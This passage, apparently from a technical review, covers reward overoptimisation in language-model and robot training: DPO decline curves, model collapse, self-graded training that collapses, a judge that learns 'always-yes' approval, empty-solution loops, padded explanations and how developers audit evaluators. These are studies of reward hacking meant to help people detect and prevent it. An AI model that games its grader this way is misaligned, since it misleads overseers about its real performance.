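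If the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, the average score can rise without limit while the generator barely changes and true quality stays the same. A checker that gives only 0 or 1 can't make heavy-tailed errors.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if quality has no upper limit, errors are independent of quality, and neither has a heavy tail. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured show that at least one of these conditions fails in practice. Independence is the most likely to fail, since a reward model that has learned to favour length will make its largest errors on replies that are too long.

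To see which kind of error real reward models make, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open models gave to thousands of token sequences. Most of the evidence pointed to light-tailed error. A search for high-scoring sequences found only small gains, and using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02 points while adding 13 nats of KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues later found gibberish that scored much higher in a newer reward model, but a fluent generator would almost never write such text, so producing it regularly would also require a large KL divergence.

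### The same curve in DPO

DPO can overoptimise even though it trains no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts. They tried seven strengths of KL penalty and had GPT-4 judge how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate generally rose and then fell.

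Runs with weak penalties often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse. The models had not yet seen any comparison twice, so repetition can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, like their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula.

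This happens because the DPO loss depends only on the compared outputs, so it doesn't stop probability from moving to others. Suppose a generator has three equally likely replies, A, B and C, and the dataset contains one person who preferred A to B and another who preferred B to A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% meet this condition, but so do 1%, 1% and 98%, even though nobody has judged C. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison, both compared outputs lost probability while some outputs outside the data gained a substantial amount.

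IPO was less prone to overoptimisation, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. Penalising length did not prevent the problem. With DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at identifying the preferred summary was closely related to the quality of the summaries it wrote, so a developer could not have detected the decline from those figures.

### When success and a fault rise together

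Optimisation can amplify an evaluator's mistake even while the main measure of true quality improves. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer that scores camera images of each attempt. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%. The share of attempts in which the robot failed but opened the upper drawer further than the middle one also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the researchers instead based the reward on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6, which could be due to chance.

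Before training, Robometer gave successful attempts an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. Most other attempts achieved little, and the average over all attempts was 0.32. As with the replies about boiling water, an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of those it can replace. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored well above that average, so both became more common while the other failures became rarer. If every attempt got its group's average score and β were 0.5, the optimum with a KL penalty would raise success from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%.

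Two common checks would not have revealed the problem. Task success was rising, and Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. The figure was only 54% for wrong-drawer failures, but there were too few of these to lower the overall figure much.

The fault also appeared on a physical robot arm. With 120 trials per condition, the arm opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time before training and 24.2% after training with Robometer, while its success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5%. The models trained on the simulator's record succeeded in 20.0% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.0%.

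In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while ignoring a decoy. Before training, Luo and colleagues also used the average scores to predict that Robometer would encourage stacking the decoy in only one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, the share of attempts that stacked the decoy rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two it fell from 18% to zero.

Stronger optimisation can turn this pattern into the familiar decline in task success. In another version of the drawer task, the robot's control model stayed fixed and training only chose among 24 preset noise patterns that shaped its movements. In the runs that used Robometer with GRPO, training concentrated on the highest-scoring patterns, wrong-drawer failures became dominant and task success fell.

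## Models that learn from their own outputs and their own grades

Robometer's scores had flaws, but the robot's actions could not change how Robometer scored them. Some training loops have no outside evaluator. In these, a developer can retrain a model on its own unscored outputs, score outputs by how well they agree with one another, or train the evaluator on the generator's outputs while the generator trains on the evaluator's scores. All three methods save most or all of the cost of labels and reference answers.

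### Retraining on unfiltered outputs

Developers increasingly train language models on text that other language models wrote. An early warning about this practice came in 2024, when Shumailov and colleagues showed that a model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered outputs drifts away from the original data and loses variety (recounted in Yi, Liu and colleagues, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, 2025). Researchers call this *model collapse*, although the term has no agreed formal definition.

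A simple example shows how the variety disappears. Suppose a model draws numbers from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In each generation, the developer draws ten numbers from the current model and fits a new bell curve to them, using their mean and their average squared distance from that mean. The ten numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the model's, so the fitted variance is on average nine-tenths of the previous one. The mean also drifts, because each sample's mean differs slightly from the model's. Eventually the model repeats a single number, typically about as far from the original mean as one random draw from the original data.

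Dividing by nine instead of ten when calculating the variance would keep the average variance across runs at 1, but a few runs with huge variances would be holding that average up. A typical run would still lose about 11% of its variance per generation.

The table gives the expected variance for this loop and for two remedies. In one, the developer adds ten fresh real numbers to the ten generated ones each time. In the other, the number of generated samples doubles every generation.

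| Generation | Ten generated numbers | Ten generated and ten real | Generated sample doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Yi and colleagues review research on both remedies. Doubling soon requires a lot of data, with more than 5 million numbers needed by generation 20. Mixing in real data can hold off the decline indefinitely, but Yi and colleagues cite a study in which even a small share of generated data hurt performance.

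Generating more raw data in a single round may not help either. When Feng and colleagues trained new models only on a generator's raw outputs, the new models did worse than the generator, even with more data. This happened with both matrix eigenvalues and news summaries.

### Where a biased filter leads

Filtering the outputs before retraining reintroduces outside information. Feng and colleagues' limit on the generator's error rate applies to one round of retraining, whereas Yi and colleagues studied what happens over many rounds if the evaluator is biased.

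Yi and colleagues analysed linear regression, in which a model estimates the coefficients that relate some inputs to an output. The evaluator has a separate estimate of those coefficients, which may be slightly wrong, and accepts an output only if it is close enough to what that estimate predicts. Filtering reduces the random error in the retrained model but pulls the model towards the evaluator's estimate. Yi and colleagues proved that the model eventually converges to that estimate. The strictness of the filter affects only how fast this happens.

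Suppose the right answer is 10, but the evaluator's estimate is 9 and it accepts anything from 7 to 11. The generator's outputs start centred on 12, with a standard deviation of 1. After each round, the centre moves to the average of the accepted outputs. With unlimited samples, the centre moves to 10.5, 10.0, 9.7 and 9.5 in the first four rounds and reaches 9.1 after ten. The error falls from 2 to almost nothing in two rounds, then rises towards 1. If the generator had started at 10, filtering would only have made it worse.

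The early gains can be large. Yi and colleagues retrained an image generator that had learned from 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds with a filter, its digits looked comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 images in the collection, whereas without the filter they had badly degraded.

Even an unbiased filter needs careful tuning. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied an evaluator that measures each output's error exactly and accepts outputs whose error is below a set limit. If retraining updates the whole model and the limit is small compared with the randomness in the outputs, the initial error shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. But when developers update only some of the model's weights, as they often do to save memory, tightening the limit can first reduce the error and then increase it. This happens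 because fewer accepted outputs are left to average out the noise, and the errors in the frozen weights remain.

Sheen and Zhou also found that adding some randomness to the outputs can help. If a generator's outputs hardly vary, the evaluator accepts them mostly where the generator was already nearly right, so retraining on the accepted outputs changes little.

### Scoring by majority vote or confidence

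A generator can also supply its own scores. In *majority voting*, it answers each question several times and the most common answer becomes the reference. Outputs that match it score 1 and the others score 0. Zuo and colleagues introduced this in 2025 as test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), so called because developers can use it on the questions they want answered. According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model may have seen those problems before.

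Other methods use the generator's confidence as the score. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including the average log probability of an output's tokens and the probability of the whole output. The second favours short outputs because it multiplies the token probabilities together. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token output scores 0.35 and a hundred-token output scores 0.00003.

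Some systems also write their own questions. In R-Zero, one model writes problems and earns the highest reward when a second model is about 50% confident in its answers. The second model trains on these problems, treating its most common answer to each as correct.

A majority vote can pick the wrong answer to most questions and still score most outputs correctly. In the TTRL study, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the scores were correct. Suppose a generator answers a question 64 times. One wrong answer appears four times, the right answer appears twice, and the other 58 outputs give various other wrong answers. The vote picks the wrong answer, but those 58 outputs still correctly score 0, so 91% of the scores are right.

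The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because in the example, giving every output a 0 would be right 97% of the time and teach the generator nothing. The vote does worse on this question because it rewards only the four outputs that share a wrong answer.

He and colleagues show that majority voting and confidence rewards strengthen the generator's existing preferences. Suppose a generator gives answer A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%. Under the update rule from the boiling-water example, three rounds of rewarding A raise its probability to 93% and cut B's to 4%. The proxy score is the same whichever answer is right, but accuracy more than doubles if A is right and falls from 35% to 4% if B is.

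These methods therefore work best when the generator's most common answer is usually right. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the most common answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of 2024 AIME problems.

### How self-grading collapses

Every self-generated reward that He and colleagues tested with a large training set raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. Gupta and Joshi report that even the most stable settings collapsed by about step 1,000. In one majority-vote run, roughly 80% of the scores were correct at first but only 48% were some 260 steps later, even though the proxy score kept rising. In another study, the generator's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as its training score rose.

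How long training lasted before collapse depended more on the starting model than on the method's settings. He et al. propose that developers run self-graded training until it collapses, then use the number of steps to predict how much the model would gain from training with correct answers.

Rahman and colleagues also found that the starting model mattered. Confidence rewards collapsed in all their settings, and majority voting gave lasting gains only to a Qwen model specialised in maths. A general-purpose Qwen model with 3 billion weights improved at science, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output, which guaranteed that its answers agreed. Llama-3.2-3B learned from majority votes on maths problems when the researchers first trained it on worked reasoning, and it learned more when they had also trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

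Training on a small set of questions is safer. He et al. saw no collapse on small sets, even when the majority answer to every question was initially wrong. This is probably because the model soon settles on one answer to each question, so all the advantages become zero and training stops before it does wider damage.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses another option, a bonus for rare answers. Suppose matching the majority earns 1 point and the bonus is −c ln(p), where p is the answer's share of the group. If 15 of 16 outputs give the same answer, each of them scores 1 + 0.06c and the remaining output scores 2.77c. Training makes the remaining output more likely only if c is above 0.37, which is 1/ln 15. The general threshold for groups of G outputs is 1/ln(G − 1). The threshold is two to three times higher if the developer adds the bonus after GRPO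 has divided the scores by their standard deviation.

On MATH-500, adding the bonus before the division prevented collapse and raised pass@32, but pass@1 was lower than with voting alone. A bonus can keep the right answer among the model's samples, but Hwang and Hwang proved that exploration that treats all answers alike can't correct a wrong majority.

### When wrong votes still give useful updates

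TTRL made Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single answers more accurate, on average, than its majority votes had been before training, when the majority of 64 answers was right on 66.4% of MATH-500. Voting must therefore have done more than push each question towards its original majority answer, because that alone could not have raised accuracy above 66.4%.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches, since each update combines contributions from many questions. With 64 or more questions in a batch, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's outputs on that question, so a wrong label hardly affected its own question. The harm depends on whether many wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

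Suppose a batch has 256 questions, and correct labels would add up to a push of 256 units in a useful direction. The vote gets 64 questions wrong, and each wrong label adds an error 5 units long. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and leave a total of about 5 × √64 = 40 units. If they all point the same way, they total 320 units, more than the useful push. Larger batches help only when the errors are unrelated, because their total then grows with the square root of the number of questions.

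To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the direction of each update with the direction correct answers would give. Their measure, corrected for sampling noise, is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. They flipped some of the correct scores, either at random or by a shared rule that penalised the longest right outputs and rewarded the shortest wrong ones.

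| Scores flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Majority votes scored about 1 on all five models tested, so their mistakes behaved like random ones (values above 1 are estimation error). In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the update still raised the expected true score on 82% of them. A confidence reward did worse because it favours the same kind of output on every question. After adjustment for length, it scored 0.94 to 0.97 on Qwen models and 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models.

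The agreement held for each update but not for the whole run. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each kind of score and checked its majority answers on MATH-500. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with correct answers. The voting errors also shared a small component from step to step, so they accumulated slightly faster than chance would predict. A shared error that small could go unnoticed for 20 steps and still do damage over several hundred, which would fit the collapses He and colleagues observed.

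### Problems lost behind a rising average

Average accuracy can hide much of the damage from self-training. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tracked Qwen3-8B's performance on 1,163 maths problems through three rounds of fine-tuning on its own solutions. The study sampled 128 answers per problem at each stage and counted a problem as lost if the model solved it at least half the time before training but less than about 41% of the time afterwards.

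The model stopped solving 88 problems it had solved before when it trained on solutions that agreed with its majority vote. When it trained on solutions that matched the reference answer, its average accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but it stopped solving 106 problems. Correct grading therefore did not prevent forgetting. The researchers had chosen problems near the limit of the model's ability, so these counts would overstate forgetting on ordinary problems.

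Some apparent losses are measurement noise. An untrained model put through the same series of evaluations appeared to lose a median of 8 problems. Judging by a single answer per problem is much noisier. An untrained model tested twice this way on 200 other problems seemed to lose 9 and gain 6.

Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three other models in which the imbalance was even greater. Together, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

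Xu and colleagues also looked for gains on 22 competition problems that the original model almost never solved. Training on solutions from a stronger model clearly improved results on 8 to 11 of them, depending on the run, while the self-training methods did so on at most two.

When the researchers instead used the majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning, all three of their runs on competition maths collapsed into endless repetition. In one run, the vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% just before the end. Over the same period, the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

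### When the evaluator trains alongside the generator

Continuing to train a judge on the generator's latest outputs should help it keep up with them. Using one model for both jobs takes the least compute. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tried this with a 7-billion-weight model from Cohere. The model wrote replies, judged them against a checklist for each prompt and trained on the results. The paper tracked the model's true quality with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. The model's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

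The cause was over-approval, which Dash and colleagues call "always-yes collapse". Suppose a reply meets three of five criteria and scores 0.6. The model can raise the score by writing a reply that meets a fourth criterion, or by learning to answer "yes" to all five. Training can lead to either change because the same weights produce both the reply and the grade. With a separate, fixed judge, only changes to the reply can raise the score.

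Training on the verdicts of a frozen copy of the starting model didn't help, but it wasn't destructive either: the IFEval score was 73.8% after 200 steps. This suggests that sharing weights between the judge and the model being trained caused the damage.

Dash and colleagues stabilised the shared model with labelled examples of correct judging, practice on its own recent outputs and a penalty for approving criteria in replies that had failed overall. Because of the labelled examples, the model no longer relied entirely on its own grades. With eight verdicts per criterion, it reached 77.0% after 100 steps. Separate judges with 20 and 120 billion weights brought the generator to 84.2% and 85.0%, but over 500 steps.

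Training an evaluator against a generator is an older idea. In generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The evaluator is trained to catch fakes, so it isn't rewarded for approving everything, and the real images continually give it outside information. These networks can collapse in their own way, with the generator producing only a few kinds of image that pass.

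A language model that earns rewards for both generating and judging can increase its reward by producing outputs that are easy to judge. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and to score pairs of its own programs, using test results to reward both tasks. They warn of an "empty solution loop", in which the model submits empty programs, correctly scores them as failures and collects the full judging reward. This can happen if the model practises judging on pairs in which both programs are wrong, so they use only pairs with at least one correct program.

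They also guard against a judge that gives every program a middling score, which is never badly wrong but doesn't distinguish correct programs from wrong ones. The judge earns a reward only if its score is within 0.2 of the true value, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. Singh and colleagues don't report how often either failure occurs without these rules. With them, the model's success rate on the first attempt was 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only to write programs.

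### How little outside checking is enough

Gupta and Joshi found that techniques for stabilising self-graded training without outside information delay collapse but can't correct a consensus that is systematically wrong. A modest amount of outside checking can do much more. In one study they describe, a majority answer counted only if the proof checker Lean could prove a formal version of it, though some wrong answers also pass this test. Models trained this way did about as well as models trained on reference answers. One averaged 35.40 across nine tests, compared with 35.56 when trained on reference answers.

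In another study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when the problems were picked at random. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, some runs also needed much more correct checking than others.

Even a poor checker can improve a vote among answers if its verdicts only adjust how much each answer counts. Gupta and Joshi cite a tool-based checker that was right about only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted. Giving the accepted answers extra weight beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, but discarding the rejected answers made results worse.

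Suppose that 4 of 16 outputs give the right answer, 5 give the same wrong answer, and the other 7 are spread across other wrong answers. The checker approves 3 of the 4 right outputs, 2 of the 5 that share a wrong answer, and 4 of the other 7, so only a third of its approvals are correct. If each approved output counts as three votes and every other output as one, the right answer gets 10 votes and the shared wrong answer gets 9.

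## Testing the evaluator and monitoring a training run

The earlier results show that accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether an evaluator is safe to train against. Best-of-n and GRPO both depend on which outputs score higher than others, so a better test is whether the evaluator ranks outputs correctly.

Developers can run this test before training with *probe pairs*, which are pairs of outputs where the developer knows which is better. The *selection error* is the chance that the evaluator scores the worse output higher, with a tie counting as half an error. If an evaluator ranks 70 of 100 pairs correctly, reverses 10 and gives equal scores in the other 20, its selection error is (10 + 20/2)/100 = 0.20. A perfect evaluator has a selection error of 0, and choosing at random gives 0.5.

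If a checker makes random errors, its selection error is half the sum of its two error rates. For example, a checker might accept 20% of wrong outputs and reject 10% of right ones. Given one right and one wrong output, it makes both mistakes 2% of the time and scores the wrong output higher. It makes exactly one mistake 26% of the time, which produces a tie. Counting half of the ties as errors gives a selection error of 0.02 + 0.13 = 0.15. Unlike the two error rates, selection error also works for evaluators that give graded scores.

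A developer can make probes by damaging a good output in known ways. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used six versions of each explanation. One was complete, one left out half the reasons, one listed every possible reason, one gave a verdict with no reasons, one gave the wrong verdict and one cited only irrelevant facts. They also recorded whether the evaluator scored the probes too high or too low on average, which requires knowing each probe's true quality on the same scale.

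### Seven faulty evaluators and an exact standard

Arunkumar and colleagues chose a task where a program can compute an answer's true quality exactly. A model had to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked an AI agent's request, such as one to send an email containing personal data. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the user's role and the number of previous violations. These features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to check every combination.

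Suppose a rule blocks any intern who tries to send data to a public website. The features "intern" and "public website" then settle the decision whatever the other eight are, and neither is enough without the other. The program finds every such minimal set of reasons for each decision. An explanation's precision is the share of the features it cites that belong to at least one minimal set. Its recall is the share of a minimal set that it cites, using whichever set gives the highest figure. True quality is

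2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall),

with deductions for excessive length or the wrong verdict.

One explanation of a blocked email cited eight features, of which only three mattered. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall was 1, so its true quality was 0.55. The sufficiency evaluator, one of the faulty evaluators, gave it full marks. This evaluator checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so an explanation that cites every feature always passes.

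The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against the exact evaluator and seven kinds of faulty evaluator, then measured true quality on 96 requests governed by new rules. Before training, true quality was 0.731. Two figures in the last column are from two runs.

| Evaluator | Fault | Selection error | Average scoring error | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
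| Outcome-only | Checks the verdict but not the reasons | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Measures recall but not precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | The same, 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | The same, 30% of the time | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
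| Language-model judge | Uses a model to identify the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Out-of-date rules | Lacks one of the access rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses similar features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |

These selection errors were measured with probes based on the rules used in training. An earlier audit on a fixed rule set gave selection errors of 0.504 for the outcome-only evaluator and 0.208 for the sufficiency evaluator.

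With the sufficiency evaluator, the proxy score on the new requests reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The generator had learned to pad its explanations with extra cited features. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations became slightly shorter in words, so a developer who tracked only length would have missed the problem.

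The outcome-only evaluator gave every output full marks almost from the start, because the generator already got the verdicts right. In 137 of 150 steps, all eight outputs in the group had the same score, so the generator learned nothing from those steps. By the end of training, the evaluator with an out-of-date rule scored outputs 0.31 to 0.38 too low, but it did little harm because it still ranked most of them correctly.

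The effect of noise depended heavily on the training settings. In an earlier setup with a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no limit on update size, true quality fell to 0.083 with 15% noise and to 0.401 in one run with the exact evaluator. Auditing the evaluator can't reveal faults elsewhere in the training system.

### What the audit predicted and what did not replicate

The researchers summarised the results with a formula for the quality lost compared with exact scoring:

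loss ≈ β · (selection error) · (share of steps in which the group's scores differ).

The best-fitting β was 1.81 for evaluators that scored too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored too low. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, close to the actual loss of 0.204. For the outcome-only run, it gives 0.07, less than half the actual loss of 0.16.

Despite the difference in β, evaluators that score too high do not always do more damage by the end of training. The recall-only evaluator and the one with 15% noise had almost the same selection error and similar losses (0.18 for recall-only, 0.19 and 0.22 for 15% noise). But the recall-only loss came from half as many updates, because half of that evaluator's groups had uniform scores.

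When Arunkumar and colleagues audited the language-model judge, the probes showed few ranking errors, even though the judge scored outputs too high. At the start of training, its scores averaged 0.884, while the outputs' true quality averaged 0.731. The researchers had informally expected the generator to exploit this gap, but by the end the run performed as well as those that used exact scores.

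The researchers fitted the formula after the first runs, so those runs can't test it. They repeated the experiment with new software, two models and eight configurations, and recorded most of their predictions in advance. The sufficiency evaluator reduced quality in all ten new runs, by more than two standard errors in seven. Evaluators that scored too high again had the larger β.

The size of the damage did not replicate. The average loss from the sufficiency evaluator was 0.22 in the original runs but only 0.02 to 0.10 in the new ones. Changing the number of trainable weights, the numerical precision or the amount of training did not explain the difference. The fitted values of β fell to 0.57 and 0.18, and the plausible range for their ratio ran from 1.0 to 10.5. A developer can therefore use selection error to help rank candidate evaluators, but not to predict how many points a run will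 lose.

The team also tested the models on real access policies. The model that had learned to pad got the highest overall score, 0.779, because its recall of 0.965 made up for a precision of only 0.702. Plotting precision and recall separately would have revealed the padding. When the team trained models on the real policies, the task was too easy. Even the exact evaluator gave uniform scores in 85 of 150 steps, and no evaluator did measurable damage.

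### Why reward-model benchmarks are a weak guide

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores on existing reward model benchmarks correlate only weakly with the quality of the generators that the reward models train. If this holds, a developer can't rely on a published benchmark score in place of the probes. The paper recommends three changes to the benchmarks.

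The better and worse responses in a test should differ as little as possible except in correctness. Otherwise a reward model can pass by recognising length or style. Each test should also compare many good and bad responses. Suppose a reward model prefers a right answer to any given wrong one 90% of the time. Given one right answer and nine wrong ones, it ranks the right one first only 39% of the time if its mistakes are independent. It would score 90% on an ordinary benchmark with one pair per question, but best-of-n would usually select a wrong answer from those ten.

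The test responses should come from a variety of models, since a reward model may be accurate on one model's writing but not another's. For a particular training run, the generator's own outputs are the most relevant. A developer can sample a few hundred per prompt and read the ones the reward model scores highest, because training will make those more common.

Kim and colleagues also warn against designing a benchmark only to predict overoptimisation. When a benchmark's results matched the degree of overoptimisation extremely closely, they were less related to performance on some other tasks.

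### What to plot during training

Training changes the outputs, so the developer has to keep testing. At regular intervals, the developer should collect the current generator's answers to new prompts and score them with both the evaluator and a more trusted measure, such as reference answers or expert review. The trusted measure must not contribute to the reward, or the generator will start optimising it as well. If the evaluator's score rises while the trusted measure stays flat or falls, the developer should investigate the run.

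Trusted measurements often take a lot of work, so simpler signs are useful between them. Average length and the share of outputs that reach the length limit can reveal padding or endless repetition. The share of outputs in the required format can show whether the generator still answers the question. Falling variety can mean that the generator now relies on one trick, and a rising share of groups with identical scores means that GRPO gets less training signal.

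None of these signs identifies the cause. Uniform scores, for example, can mean that every answer is right or that the evaluator accepts everything. Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a book about failed runs on small computing budgets, recommends first checks for common symptoms. The table adapts five of these checks. *Entropy* measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

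| Symptom | What to check first |
|---|---|
| The score stays at zero | Differences within groups, the code that extracts answers, and the format reward |
| The score rises but test results fall | Each part of the score, and what the model is actually doing |
| Entropy collapses, then shoots up | Entropy, the spread of scores, and output length |
| The score is above zero but the model solves no more problems | Whether the task is within the model's reach, and how rare rewards are |
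| Test results change and nobody can reproduce them | The number of questions, the sampling settings, and the answer-extraction code |

In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### A legal model that stopped answering

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes a failed run in enough detail to follow it from start to finish. Sahoo and Shenk deliberately chose a bad evaluator to see what a model would do if training rewarded it for sounding like a lawyer. The model, Qwen3-8B, had to answer yes-or-no legal questions in at most 256 tokens and finish with a line stating its answer.

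The evaluator counted citations, legal terms and words. It measured how far each count was above the original model's average, in standard deviations, and capped the result at 3. It then added the three results, weighted 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. The answer itself had no effect on the score.

A probe pair would have exposed this before training. Changing "Yes" to "No" on the last line leaves all three counts the same, so the evaluator gives the same score to a right answer and an otherwise identical wrong one. Its selection error on such pairs is exactly 0.5.

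Outputs were limited to 256 tokens, but the evaluator kept rewarding extra length up to about 308 words, far more than would fit, so the outputs grew towards the limit. They averaged 136 tokens at step 5 and 250 over the second half of the 476 training steps, and by the end the average had reached the limit. Because the answer came last, the limit increasingly cut it off. The smoothed proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during the run.

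| Measure on 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct answers, as a share of answers given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per output | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per output | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per output | 107 | 193 |

Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a correctness score during training, which gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. The score barely changed, because right and wrong answers both became rare. On the test questions, the original model's average would have been 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, and the trained model's would have been 0.07 − 0.04 = 0.03. The share of properly formatted answers, or plain accuracy with missing answers counted as wrong, would have shown the failure much more clearly.

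Sahoo and Shenk did not test the trained model with a higher length limit, which would be the next step in diagnosing the failure. If the answers reappeared, the limit had been cutting them off; otherwise, the model had learned to avoid answering. The model also gave too few answers for their accuracy to show whether its legal reasoning had suffered. It gave only about 35 on this set of questions and five on a separate set of 84, and only one of those five was right.

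They also checked whether the citations in the trained model's outputs looked real. Every case name they extracted passed a check of its form, but only a search of a legal database could show whether the cases exist.

### How large a drop a test can detect

A drop in accuracy of 43 points is hard to miss, but most declines start much smaller. If a model answers n independent questions and its true accuracy is p, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

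√( p(1 − p)/n ).

With 400 questions and 50% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The measured accuracy will fall within about 5 points of the true accuracy 95% of the time.

Comparing two versions of the model on separate sets of 400 questions combines the sampling errors of both scores, so the standard error of the difference is 3.5 points. A measured drop must be at least 6.9 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The true drop must be about 9.9 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 2-point drop equally reliably would take about 9,800 questions per version.

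Using the same questions both times can make the test much more sensitive. Suppose that on a 400-question test, the new version misses 30 questions the old one got right and answers 10 correctly that the old one missed, a net drop of 5 points. If the two versions were equally accurate, the 40 differences would split about evenly, with a standard deviation of 3.2 questions. A split of 30 to 10 is 3.2 standard deviations from even, which is strong evidence of a decline. If each version had been tested on a separate set of questions, a 5-point drop would be only 1.4 standard errors from zero.

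Frequent testing produces false alarms. If a developer makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one apparent change is 64%. Picking the best version by its score also tends to overstate how good it is. Among 20 equally good versions, each tested on a fresh set of 400 questions at 50% accuracy, the winner's score will be about 4.7 points too high on average. The developer should therefore check an alarm, or the final choice, on questions that weren't used to produce it.

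Small tests can mislead. Verma describes a comparison on 36 questions whose ranking changed when the test grew to 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 questions and 2.2 with 500. Arunkumar and colleagues used only eight requests for their checks during training. The spread of their final results suggests that those checks had a standard error of about 0.06, roughly the size of the fall from 0.731 to 0.667 that they later measured on 96 requests.

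Testing with more questions can't remove differences between training runs. Arunkumar and colleagues' two runs with exact scores ended 0.067 apart, a larger gap than error in the final test would normally produce. A developer who compares two evaluators using one run each may mistake this variation for an effect of the evaluator.

### Models that act on what they think earns reward

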